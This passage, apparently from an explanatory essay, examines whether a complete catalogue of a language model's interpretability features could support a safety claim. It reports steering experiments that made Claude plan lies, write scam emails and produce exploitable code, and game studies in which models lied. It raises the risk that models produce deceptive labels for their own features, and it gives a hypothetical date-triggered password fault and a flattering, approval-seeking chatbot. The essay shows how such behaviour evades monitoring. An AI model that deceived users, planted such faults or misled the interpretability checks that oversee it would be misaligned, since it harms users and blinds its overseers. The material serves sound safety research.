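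The cross-layer transcoder shortens the chains of latents between the prompt and the output. In one example, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. On a prompt asking for the country that matches Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder replaced all of them with latents at layer 1.

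For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the input through latents, with no reconstruction error along the way, when they used the cross-layer transcoder, and 37 per cent when they used separate ones. A different score, which also counts partial explanations, was almost the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78. On an attempted jailbreak that asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was reconstruction error, and the researchers could not trace what had caused the model to refuse.

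*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applies the method to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and reports recovering 82 to 89 per cent of the original performance. These figures aren't comparable with the 50 per cent for the language model, which measures how often the predicted next token matched.

Merging layers can also remove things that belong in the catalogue. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforcing each other through successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model does work this way, the merged description is wrong about the mechanism.

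*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows a related problem in a toy model whose true circuits are known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. In preliminary evidence from real language models, separate and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

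Suppose a model maps Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step that represents Dallas being in Texas. A transcoder that maps Dallas directly to Austin can reproduce the answer without a latent for that step. In a safety check, the missing step could be the dangerous one, and a good match with the model's outputs would not reveal the omission.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the MLP's own neurons instead of a learned dictionary and found such intermediate steps in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Small groups of neurons mapped a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the model's answer. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

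Neurons can be counted because the model's design fixes their number and each one belongs to a single layer, but a full list of neurons is not a full list of features. The subject–verb agreement result covers one narrow grammatical task, so it doesn't show that neurons would make a readable catalogue of everything the model represents.

### What attention leaves out of the count

Each attention layer contains several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights, which together form the attention pattern. In Anthropic's research notes of July 2025, Olah describes a head as a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what information it moves.

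Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed when they traced a prompt, so their graphs show what information moved but not why it moved from one token rather than another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". A common kind of attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current one. Their method omits this matching step and shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

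The omission was more serious for a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to an active latent for tokens following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated manually and found three latents that appeared to mark correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these were crucial, but the researchers still didn't know the full mechanism. Arora and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed when they worked out which neurons mattered, so replacing latents with neurons leaves the same omission.

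Researchers also cannot assume that each attention head does one job, because attention features may be in superposition across heads, so that several heads together do something that none does alone. In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah wrote that a year earlier he might have listed this as a "very tertiary" problem, after superposition and scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists it among the major barriers to understanding a model.

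One could describe attention through pairs of features, one for the attending token and one for the token it might attend to. Each pair would have a weight that raises or lowers attention. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A million features on each side would make a trillion pairs, before counting separate heads.

Attention also makes it harder to decide what counts as a new feature. Olah gives the example of a feature X that detects a property of the current token. One attention head can turn it into "the previous token had property X", and another into "produce an output with property X". He expects each version to correspond one to one with the original, and often its direction to be a fixed transformation of the original's. A crosscoder would not merge the versions, because they are active on different tokens. So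 someone could count three features for every X, or one feature and two general rules for transforming features.

### What a whole-model total has to specify

In the invented model, four ways of counting give these totals:

| Counting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Add up the three layers' totals | 3,000,000 |
| Count each persistent feature once | 1,600,000 |
| Also include the 1,400,000 spread features | 3,000,000 |
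| Also count a "previous token" and an "output" version of every feature | 9,000,000 |

Researchers who report a feature total for a whole model also need to report the rule that produced it. They need to name the layers they read and state whether they read the residual stream, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs or all of these. They also need to state when representations in different layers count as the same feature, and how they count transformed versions of a feature.

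The total also depends on how the minimum feature size is applied, because a minimum of 0.4 excludes the spread features if applied to each layer but includes them if applied to their sum across layers. If the total comes from a joint dictionary, the researchers should report how well the dictionary reproduces the model's behaviour and compare it with separate dictionaries to look for intermediate steps that merging has removed.

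Researchers can leave attention patterns out of the total, but their completeness claim then can't cover those patterns. It can't rule out dangerous behaviour that depends on which earlier words the model attends to.

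## Checking the entries one by one

Even if researchers solved all these problems and had a complete list of a model's features, they would still have to work out which entries are dangerous. At one minute per entry, a person working 40 hours a week would need about eight years to read a million entries.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, says that its dictionaries contain too many latents "to inspect exhaustively", so the researchers searched for particular ones. They gave the model a prompt about a concept and looked at which latents were most active. Many of these responded to punctuation or wording, so the researchers often used sets of prompts instead, keeping latents that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on similar prompts without it. Targeted searches like these are a sensible way to find dangers that someone has already thought of, but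 they lack the main attraction of a full list, which was that it could reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

### How language models write and grade the labels

Covering every entry requires automation. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each latent is active.
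2. Show a language model, called the explainer, 40 short excerpts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a brief description.
3. Give that description to another language model, called the scorer, with a mixture of excerpts that do and don't activate the latent. The label's score depends on how well the scorer tells them apart.

The scorer can judge whole excerpts (detection) or judge whether the right tokens are marked (fuzzing). In an older method, simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's strength at every token. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million latents at $200. Scoring the labels by fuzzing, with 100 excerpts per latent, would cost about $6,800 with an open model, and simulation could cost far more. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

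A high score is limited evidence that a label is right. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models both write and grade the labels, with no correct answers to compare them against. Explainers can give contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and scoring methods can give conflicting scores to the same description. Studies that include manual checks typically cover about a hundred latents. Even if all hundred were labelled correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 wrong labels in a million.

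Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, which is a particular concern if a model labels its own features. Their system compares three explainers and three scoring methods and flags the cases that most need human review. Agreement among explainers makes a label more credible, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may result from a shared bias.

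### Labels that are too broad, and weak activations

Many labels describe more than the latent responds to. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the sample, the label will probably just be "Tom" and still get a perfect score. In an informal test, language models turned labels into search patterns, which the researchers compared with the latents' activity. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees.

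A plausible label can fail completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent labelled as web development instructions in the public database Neuronpedia. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the latent at all, because it responded to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

A better label doesn't help if the latent itself is inactive on some of the relevant texts. In August 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a "flower" latent might be active on a description of one flower but not on a description of another. Tian, Tian and Hu measured such gaps without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each latent, they had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate it, then counted how many of the new texts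 also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts seem to have matched the originals well. People rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it. Tian and colleagues also found that wider dictionaries had larger gaps on average. In their example, a latent labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests.

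Labels are least reliable when a latent is weakly active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that activates most strongly almost entirely on references to the bridge, but also activates weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. A latent for transport infrastructure is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to use. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples fit those examples well but fail on weaker ones, while labels based on the whole range are sometimes too vague to be useful.

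Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, asked people to find the one excerpt in five that did not activate a latent. People were right 65 per cent of the time on average and 78 per cent of the time for the strongest activations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. About one latent in seven scored below 30 per cent. In a variant, all five excerpts activated the latent, four very strongly and one very weakly. A language model picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time, so strong and weak activations of the same latent often look different, and one label may not describe both.

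The Sonnet researchers were not very worried about this, because the largest activations affect behaviour most and very weak ones probably mean little. That is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour. But a checker who ignores weak activations assumes that no dangerous behaviour depends on them, and the label provides no evidence for that.

### Twenty dangerous entries in a million

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000,000 entries, 20 of them dangerous. An automated checker catches 95 per cent of the dangerous entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 10,000 harmless entries and, on average, 19 dangerous ones. If a person spends ten minutes on each flagged entry, the review will take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year.

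A company could afford that, but the review covers only what the checker flagged. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it catches all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that at least one dangerous entry gets through, even if the human reviewers make no mistakes.

For a 99 per cent chance of catching all 20, the checker would have to catch about 99.95 per cent of dangerous entries. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it reaches that rate, researchers would have to test it on about 6,000 entries known to be dangerous, without a miss. The largest sets of deception-related latents in the studies described below contain only about a hundred. Researchers can create more test cases by training models with planted goals, though these may be easier to catch than dangers that arise on their own.

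A second checker helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Together the two would have a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20, but they would also raise about 20,000 false alarms. But if both checkers rely on the same wrong label, the second adds nothing. In the extreme case where the errors on all 20 entries are perfectly correlated, a single checker has a 95 per cent chance of catching all 20 and a 5 per cent chance of missing all 20.

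### Dangerous concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Even an error-free checker would flag many entries in any capable model, because a model has to represent deception and crime to understand text about them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports latents for secrecy, manipulation, self-improving AI and scam emails, besides those for biological weapons, treacherous turns and biding one's time. The texts that activate these latents most strongly are often mundane. For the treacherous-turn latent, they include complaints about websites that add advertising once they dominate a market.

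The researchers used steering to test whether these latents influence behaviour. Steering means fixing a latent's strength at a chosen value while the model writes its answer. The researchers chose a multiple of the highest value they had observed in ordinary text.

| Latent | Strength relative to maximum | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret |
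| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email, which it otherwise refused to do |
| Unsafe code | 5 times | Wrote code with a memory error that attackers can exploit |
| Internal conflict | 2 times | Admitted that it could not really forget a word, after claiming by default that it had |

These results support the labels, because each latent changed Claude's behaviour in a way that fits its description. But the researchers set the latents to strengths that they did not reach in ordinary text. When the researchers turned up a latent for hatred to 20 times its maximum, Claude produced racist abuse, but they said this did not mean Claude would do so in normal operation.

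"Scaling Monosemanticity" distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying in the real world. A deception latent is evidence that the model knows about lies, and steering can show that the latent can make the model lie. To find out whether the model lies to its users, researchers have to observe its behavior without steering.

A check based on labels can also miss an important latent, such as the one for internal conflict. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have complied. They found the latent by looking at what was active just before that false claim. A checker looking for dangerous concepts would probably have passed an entry labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas", and the researchers themselves wrote that they might not have predicted its role.

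### When a feature is active and what it causes

Some evidence suggests that latents labelled "deception" can be inactive while a model deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive during the lies, and only one for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 deception-related latents, and none of the changes stopped the lying. Adjusting a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method of adjusting latents worked.

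DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and other experiments give conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) also steered deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Steering that latent had failed to stop the lying in the game. The model scored 0.44 on a test of truthfulness with the group of latents suppressed and 0.20 with it amplified. The latents may therefore affect how truthfully the model answers factual questions without controlling whether it lies to win a game.

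*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest success. The researchers manually identified 112 deception features in a small Qwen model. Suppressing the ten most common made every deceptive response honest. Amplifying the same ten made 21 per cent of the honest responses deceptive, but it also made half of the deceptive ones honest. Since both changes reduced deception on some prompts, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from specifically removing deception.

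A feature can also track deception without causing it. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separated lies from honest answers with a score of 0.93, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers asked a small model questions it knew the answers to and added that direction to its activations, the model never gave a specific false answer. At moderate strength, it said it was unsure. Such a direction could be useful for detecting lies, but removing it might not prevent them.

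A checker therefore has to ask when the feature is active and what it causes, rather than whether a dangerous concept is present. Knowing when it is active isn't enough. When the Sonnet researchers asked Claude questions about itself, one of the most active latents represented AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warned against taking this as a sign of malicious goals, since Claude might use the same latent to explain that its training made it harmless.

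Most automated labels do not cover what a feature causes, because the language model writing them sees only the texts that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a checker might have dismissed it as uninterpretable. They therefore also had language models describe how the output changes when a latent is turned up. These descriptions explained many latents that ordinary labelling could not.

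A feature's activation strength is also a poor guide to its effect. When Claude worked out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was the 70th most active, but it had one of the five largest effects on the answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

For a claim about biological weapons, the Sonnet researchers suggested asking which features must be active, and which inactive, for Claude to give advice on making them. A checker could test the 10,000 harmless entries flagged in the example by suppressing each one on 1,000 prompts, which would take 10 million runs of the model. But an entry like the internal-conflict latent might not be flagged. Testing the whole catalogue this way would take a billion runs and would still miss harm that arises only when several harmless features combine.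 Attribution, which takes less computation, estimates the effects of all the active latents on an answer at once. In the Kobe Bryant example, eight of the ten latents it ranked highest were among the ten with the largest measured effects.

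## Why a complete list does not explain the model

Suppose researchers have listed all 1,000,000 features of a model, every label is accurate, and the checkers have found no dangerous entry. Four of the five premises behind the safety claim then hold. The remaining premise is that dangerous behaviour requires a feature a checker could recognise as dangerous. Whether this premise is true depends on how the model uses its features, which the list does not show.

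### Harmless entries that combine

A million features form about 500 billion pairs and about 170 quadrillion groups of three. A computer that tested a thousand combinations a second would need 16 years for the pairs and five million years for the groups of three. Most combinations probably don't matter. If each feature had strong connections to only 100 others, 50 million pairs would remain, and the same computer could test them in 14 hours. But the test would need a criterion for recognizing dangerous combinations, and some dangerous combinations may not meet it.

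Suppose a coding assistant has three features, each with a strength of 0 or 1. A is active when the text gives a date after 2026, and B when the text is code for a login page. C makes the model mark a field in a form as optional, which is useful when the form asks for a phone number. On login pages, the model's weights set

C = max(0, A + B − 1).

C is then active only if the page is dated after 2026, and on those pages the model makes the password optional. A checker could reasonably pass all three entries. Suppressing the features one at a time would reveal the fault only on a login page dated after 2026, and the checker has no reason to test such a page.

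If the 1 in the formula were a 2, C would never be active on login pages and the fault would disappear, but the list of features would stay the same. So the fifth premise can be false even when the other four are true. Nobody knows how often real models contain combinations like this.

### The assumptions behind the list

A list of features can describe a model fully only if the model stores everything in the form that the list records. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions:

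- Under the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions.
- Under the strong version, they represent all of their features this way, or the vast majority.

Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was giving his own views, thinks much of the research also relies on an assumption of monosemanticity, which holds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

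If the strong version and the monosemanticity assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue completely describes the model. Smith argues that enumerative safety depends on both, and either could be false while the other is true. A network might store everything as directions, many of which make no sense to people, or it might use only concepts that people understand but store some of them in another format.

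Smith considers the weak version well supported. He doubts the strong one, because many examples of features that are directions do not show that the rest are directions too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found the strong version false for some models. In the discussion of his essay, Smith added that the strong version seems to predict that a sufficiently wide or well-tuned autoencoder should settle on a fixed set of features. He said he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The later result on embedding models, where most latents reappeared in larger dictionaries, is some evidence for such a set, at least among common features.

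If a feature is a direction by definition, a complete list of features can still omit whatever the model represents in some other way. If the strong hypothesis is false, then, the count is unaffected, but the fifth premise is undermined because the danger might lie in something that is not a feature.

The largest guesses at the feature total, such as the one based on San Francisco's coffee shops, also depend on the strong version. Smith points out that a fact the model can recall implies an undiscovered feature only if the model has to have a direction for everything it has learned.

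### Entries with no meaning of their own

Some variables in a computer program make sense only inside the program. A loop counter, for example, counts how many times the program has repeated a step. Smith thinks a network could have a direction for something similar. The label "counts repetitions" would be accurate, but it would not show what the network was repeating. The same counter could be used in a harmless calculation or a harmful one.

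Researchers may already have observed something close to a counter in a feature for the nth item in a list. But Smith notes that this feature tracks a visible property of the text, while the counter he has in mind would operate within a single run of the network. He sees no reason such counters should not exist, unless a single run can perform only shallow computations.

Networks can use steps people would not expect. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Someone who found one of those waves in a catalogue might describe its shape correctly without guessing that it helped to add numbers.

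This argument challenges the fourth premise, that the checkers judge every entry correctly. It succeeds if they have to judge each entry by itself. If they can also study the program around the counter, they may be able to work out what the counter is for, so the argument shows that the check is much harder rather than impossible.

Smith also argues that even an entry with an obvious meaning can mean different things in different places. He adapts a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and says that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, he found several latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. For many of these latents, the examples with the strongest activations across a large sample of text suggested something more specific. A label based on those examples would leave out the latents'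 role in the grammar circuit.

In "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues called a representation decomposable if it breaks down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. They hoped that neural networks' representations would be decomposable, and considered this the most important property for understanding a network.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides a clearer example of one feature with two uses. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They then suppressed those features and turned up one for "green". This affected the last word of the line only when done at the line break.

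The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled, so "the word green" is an accurate label. But at the end of a line of verse, the feature also serves as a plan for what to write next. A checker could read every entry in the catalogue without learning that the model plans ahead.

That is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because the checkers judge each entry in the list, while the harm may depend on where the model uses the feature. They could describe each use separately, but they would first have to find all the uses, which the list does not contain.

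### Rules that no feature represents

A model may also follow a rule that no part of it represents. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the assumption that computation requires representation. An explicit representation is a part of the system that stands for something, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. A tacit representation is a complex disposition to behave in a certain way, and it does not break down into explicit rules or pieces of knowledge.

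A person choosing a legal chess move probably pictures the board, but they must still choose a legal move on the pictured board. If every such choice required consulting another representation, the process would never end, so at some point the person must be able to choose without consulting one. Similarly, a network could look up a stored rule for how knights move, or it could have circuits and rules of thumb that together produce legal knight moves. In the second case, a complete list of the network's features would have no entry for the rule.

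Smith also gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Some judgements about a position can be read directly from the network. But if the program chooses a move because it did better over a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for that choice may not be represented anywhere. Something in the program must correspond to the chosen move, but it represents only the decision.

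AlphaZero's search is separate from its network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. He uses AlphaZero only to show that tacit computation exists. A language model that writes out several plans and keeps the one that works is also searching, but people can read those plans.

The same could be true of goals. Smith observes that many animals act as if trying to maximise their reproductive success. They do so through many separate behaviours, without representing the goal. Suppose that training on users' ratings gives a chatbot hundreds of small habits, such as opening with praise, softening criticism and agreeing about matters of taste. Together, these could make it pursue approval at the expense of accuracy, even though none of its features represents approval.

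The fifth premise requires every dangerous behaviour to involve a dangerous feature. Tacit representation is a logically valid objection to this premise, because a model can act towards an end that none of its features represents. The experiment in which a Gemma model lied while most of its deception latents stayed inactive is consistent with this objection, but the result could also mean that the dictionary had missed the right features.

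A defender could limit the claim to deliberate harm. In his 2023 note, Olah suggested that we might be concerned only with "deliberate" failures, though he thought it very unclear how to define them. To lie deliberately, a model presumably has to track what is true and what the listener believes. The model is more likely to represent these explicitly, but someone checking the list would judge both representations safe, because an honest teacher needs them too and the lie would come from how the model combined them.

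Smith's argument leaves a large role for features. He distinguishes showing that a problem exists from guaranteeing that none does. If researchers find a feature that makes a model deceive people, they have found a real problem, whatever else the model represents tacitly. But researchers who find no such feature can rule out deception only by assuming that it would have to appear as a feature.

### Whether the list describes the model

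*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disputes the assumption made so far that the list contains the features the model uses. It distinguishes the features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers a layer produces, from the features of the model, which are the units in which the model computes. Methods that examine each layer in isolation are likely to find the features of the activations.

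A model's activations can contain patterns that the model does not use. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but in all the available data the pairs lie on a complicated curve. The curve will appear in the activations, and researchers could put it in the catalogue even though it plays no part in the model's calculations.

The opposite can happen too, when the model uses something that does not stand out in the activations. The post describes a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². A smaller version needs only three neurons, which measure how far x exceeds 0, 1 and 2. The next layer receives

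max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2).

When x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, weights of 1, 2 and 2 on the three neurons give the next layer 0, 1, 4 or 9, the squares of x. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 would give it 0, 2, 4 or 6. The neurons' activations are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone whether the model was squaring x or doubling it.

This particular gap would close if the catalogue also covered the next layer, where the square might appear as a feature. The researchers' larger example is harder to fix. They imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons but needs only one direction in the ten-dimensional space those neurons span. A dictionary would probably divide that space into other directions, which could look meaningful because they are active on roughly the right inputs. The catalogue could then be long and readable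 but describe mostly by-products of the computation.

If the researchers are right, the first two premises would be much less useful, because N would be the number of features of the activations. A catalogue could list all of them without listing the units in which the model computes.

Critics who discussed the post thought its title was overstated. One argued that researchers can test whether the model uses a pattern by changing the pattern and observing the output. Another saw little harm in a dictionary that broke the features down differently from the model. If an autoencoder learns colour-and-shape pairs, for instance, researchers can add up the effects of all the red shapes to find the effect of red. This critic thought knowing which concepts a model represents mattered more than knowing exactly how it arranges them.

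One of the post's defenders replied that the same could be said of the neurons. The neurons describe the activations perfectly, and in theory researchers could recover the model's features from them by studying what later layers do, but recovering those features is the problem researchers are trying to solve. The defender also accepted that the post had no conclusive argument, which was why its title included the words "may be doomed".

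The critics have a good case when the goal is to explain a particular answer, since researchers can check each feature against the model's behaviour. Their reply is weaker when the claim is that the list is complete. If researchers have to study the later layers to find out what belongs on the list, they can't finish it before studying the circuits.

Another commenter called enumeration naive because it ignores compositional structure, the general rules by which a model builds many representations from a few parts. We expect a capable model to develop such rules. The commenter proposed starting from a latent, identifying the general category it belongs to, and then looking for the mechanism that produces the whole category.

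Another objection in the discussion was that a model can cause harm because it lacks a concept. A medical assistant with no feature for drug allergies could give fatal advice even if every feature it has is harmless. This is another way for the fifth premise to fail. A complete list would help here, but only if someone thought to check it for the missing feature.

### What the proposal promised

Elhage and colleagues called the ability to make statements about all features "a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuits don't exist", which is a weaker claim than that a complete list would prove a model safe. They also explain that a weight is a number that connects two things, and that people can usually interpret it only if they understand both. On this view, researchers need the list before they can interpret the circuits, so it is no objection to the list that it leaves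 out the connections.

A list can also make the search for circuits much smaller. Suppose 20 of the million features represent deception. To show that none of them directly influences what the model tells users, researchers would have to examine at most about 20 million pairs, instead of 500 billion. That would be progress towards a safety claim, and it allows for the fact that a model can know about lies without telling them. But it would not cover the optional password, because researchers would not have thought to start from any of the features in its circuit.

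Olah suggests that features may be organised, which would make a very long list easier to understand. Vision models contain families of similar features that differ in one respect, such as orientation, size or colour, and the circuits that produce them vary in the same regular way. Language models have neurons for "token X in language Y", which he treats as a simple family with two variables. A family covering 50,000 tokens in 20 languages would have a million members, but one sentence could describe it. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because they know how it is structured.

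Families would answer part of the commenter's objection, since they are a form of compositional structure. They would also help with the check, because researchers could study a few members and find a rule that predicts the connections of the rest. A member that breaks the pattern could be dangerous, such as one token in one language with an extra connection. If the researchers had found the right rule, a computer could look for these exceptions by comparing each member's weights with the predicted ones.

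Olah also hopes to find structures larger than families. In some vision models whose layers were split into branches, similar neurons gathered in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that neurons in an ordinary network are organised in a similar way, judging by how strongly they connect to one another. He wonders whether networks contain something like organs, and whether the same features recur in different networks, so that work on one model would carry over to the next.

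Most of his evidence comes from vision models, and the sorting into branches broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition. Smith is sceptical of the underlying hope and cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. Smith concedes that Sutton may be wrong and that his attitude is a bit defeatist.

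### How far circuit tracing has got

Circuit tracing is the most direct test of whether researchers can use a list of features to explain a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder. They write that identifying features "is not sufficient to understand the model", because researchers must also know how the features interact.

Researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph of active features showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer route, they suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

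This is good evidence that the Texas features influence the answer. The list alone could not have provided it, because a list with entries for Dallas, Texas and Austin would be the same whether Claude computed the answer in two steps, retrieved it in one, or did both.

However, the researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said this share was difficult to estimate precisely. Even in the successful cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

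Explaining a quarter of the prompts therefore does not mean explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour. The researchers chose the prompts, and they say that the cases they present are a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. They call these cases existence proofs because they show that a mechanism operates in a certain context, whereas a safety claim about circuits has to rule out a mechanism in every context. These results date from March 2025 and concern one model, so better methods may raise the share, but explaining every prompt in a sample would still leave out prompts like the one with the late login page.

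More recent work suggests that some representations matter much more than others for reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a new technique, the Jacobian lens, to identify the representations that a model is ready to put into words, called the J-space. The model can report what is in the J-space, deliberately hold it in mind and use it for intermediate reasoning steps that it does not write out.

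In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

If harmful plans have to pass through the J-space, checkers could focus on a small part of the model without knowing the total number of features. This approach would suit the deliberate failures Olah had in mind. The patterns in the J-space are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so a dictionary trained to minimise reconstruction error may give them little weight. A low overall error would then be poor evidence that the catalogue covers them.

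But the model does most things without using the J-space, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. The chatbot's flattery could well bypass the J-space too. If so, a check of the J-space would miss it, and in a complete list the features behind it would look like ordinary features of polite conversation.

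## Testing a catalogue with known and planted concepts

Researchers can test a catalogue without knowing how many features the model has. They choose concepts they know the model contains, either because the model's behavior shows them or because the researchers planted them, and measure what share of these the catalogue includes. What they can infer from that share about the rest of the model depends on how they chose the concepts.

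### Looking for concepts the model has

In a recall test, researchers draw concepts at random from a list, confirm that the model has each one, and check whether the catalogue has an entry for it. The London boroughs test was a small version of this, in which the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had latents for about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Suppose researchers test 300 concepts and find them all. If the catalogue lacks a share p of the concepts on the list, the chance of this result is

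(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the catalogue lacked 1 per cent of the list, the chance of finding no misses in 300 tests would be about 0.05. If the researchers find none, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the catalogue lacks less than about 1 per cent of the list. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n when nothing is missing in n tests. With three misses in 300, the limit would rise to about 2.6 per cent.

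If a perfect score only limits the gaps to one per cent, the catalogue could still be missing 10,000 concepts from a list of a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests, more than the number of concepts on the list, so the researchers would have to check the whole list.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as finding a concept. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* counts a concept as recovered if a latent's F1 score for it exceeds a chosen threshold. The score is high only if the latent is active on most occurrences of the concept and on little else. When the paper's researchers looked for word prefixes, places and biological species in two embedding models, they recovered the most concepts at every level of generality with dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, the two largest sizes. A recall test can thus show, without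 any estimate of the feature total, that a larger dictionary is better.

A miss is harder to interpret than a find, because the model may be able to answer questions about a concept without having a separate feature for it, as in the New York City example. Counting every such case as a miss makes the catalogue look less complete than it is, but this is safer than making it look more complete.

The rule of three covers only concepts chosen in the same way as the 300. If researchers take the 300 from the titles of encyclopedia articles, the result provides little evidence about concepts that have no article. A danger that nobody has thought of can't be on a list that people wrote, so finding 300 other concepts is no evidence that the catalogue contains it. For example, a list of dangers would probably have left out internal conflict, even though a latent for it played a part in Claude 3 Sonnet's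 false claim.

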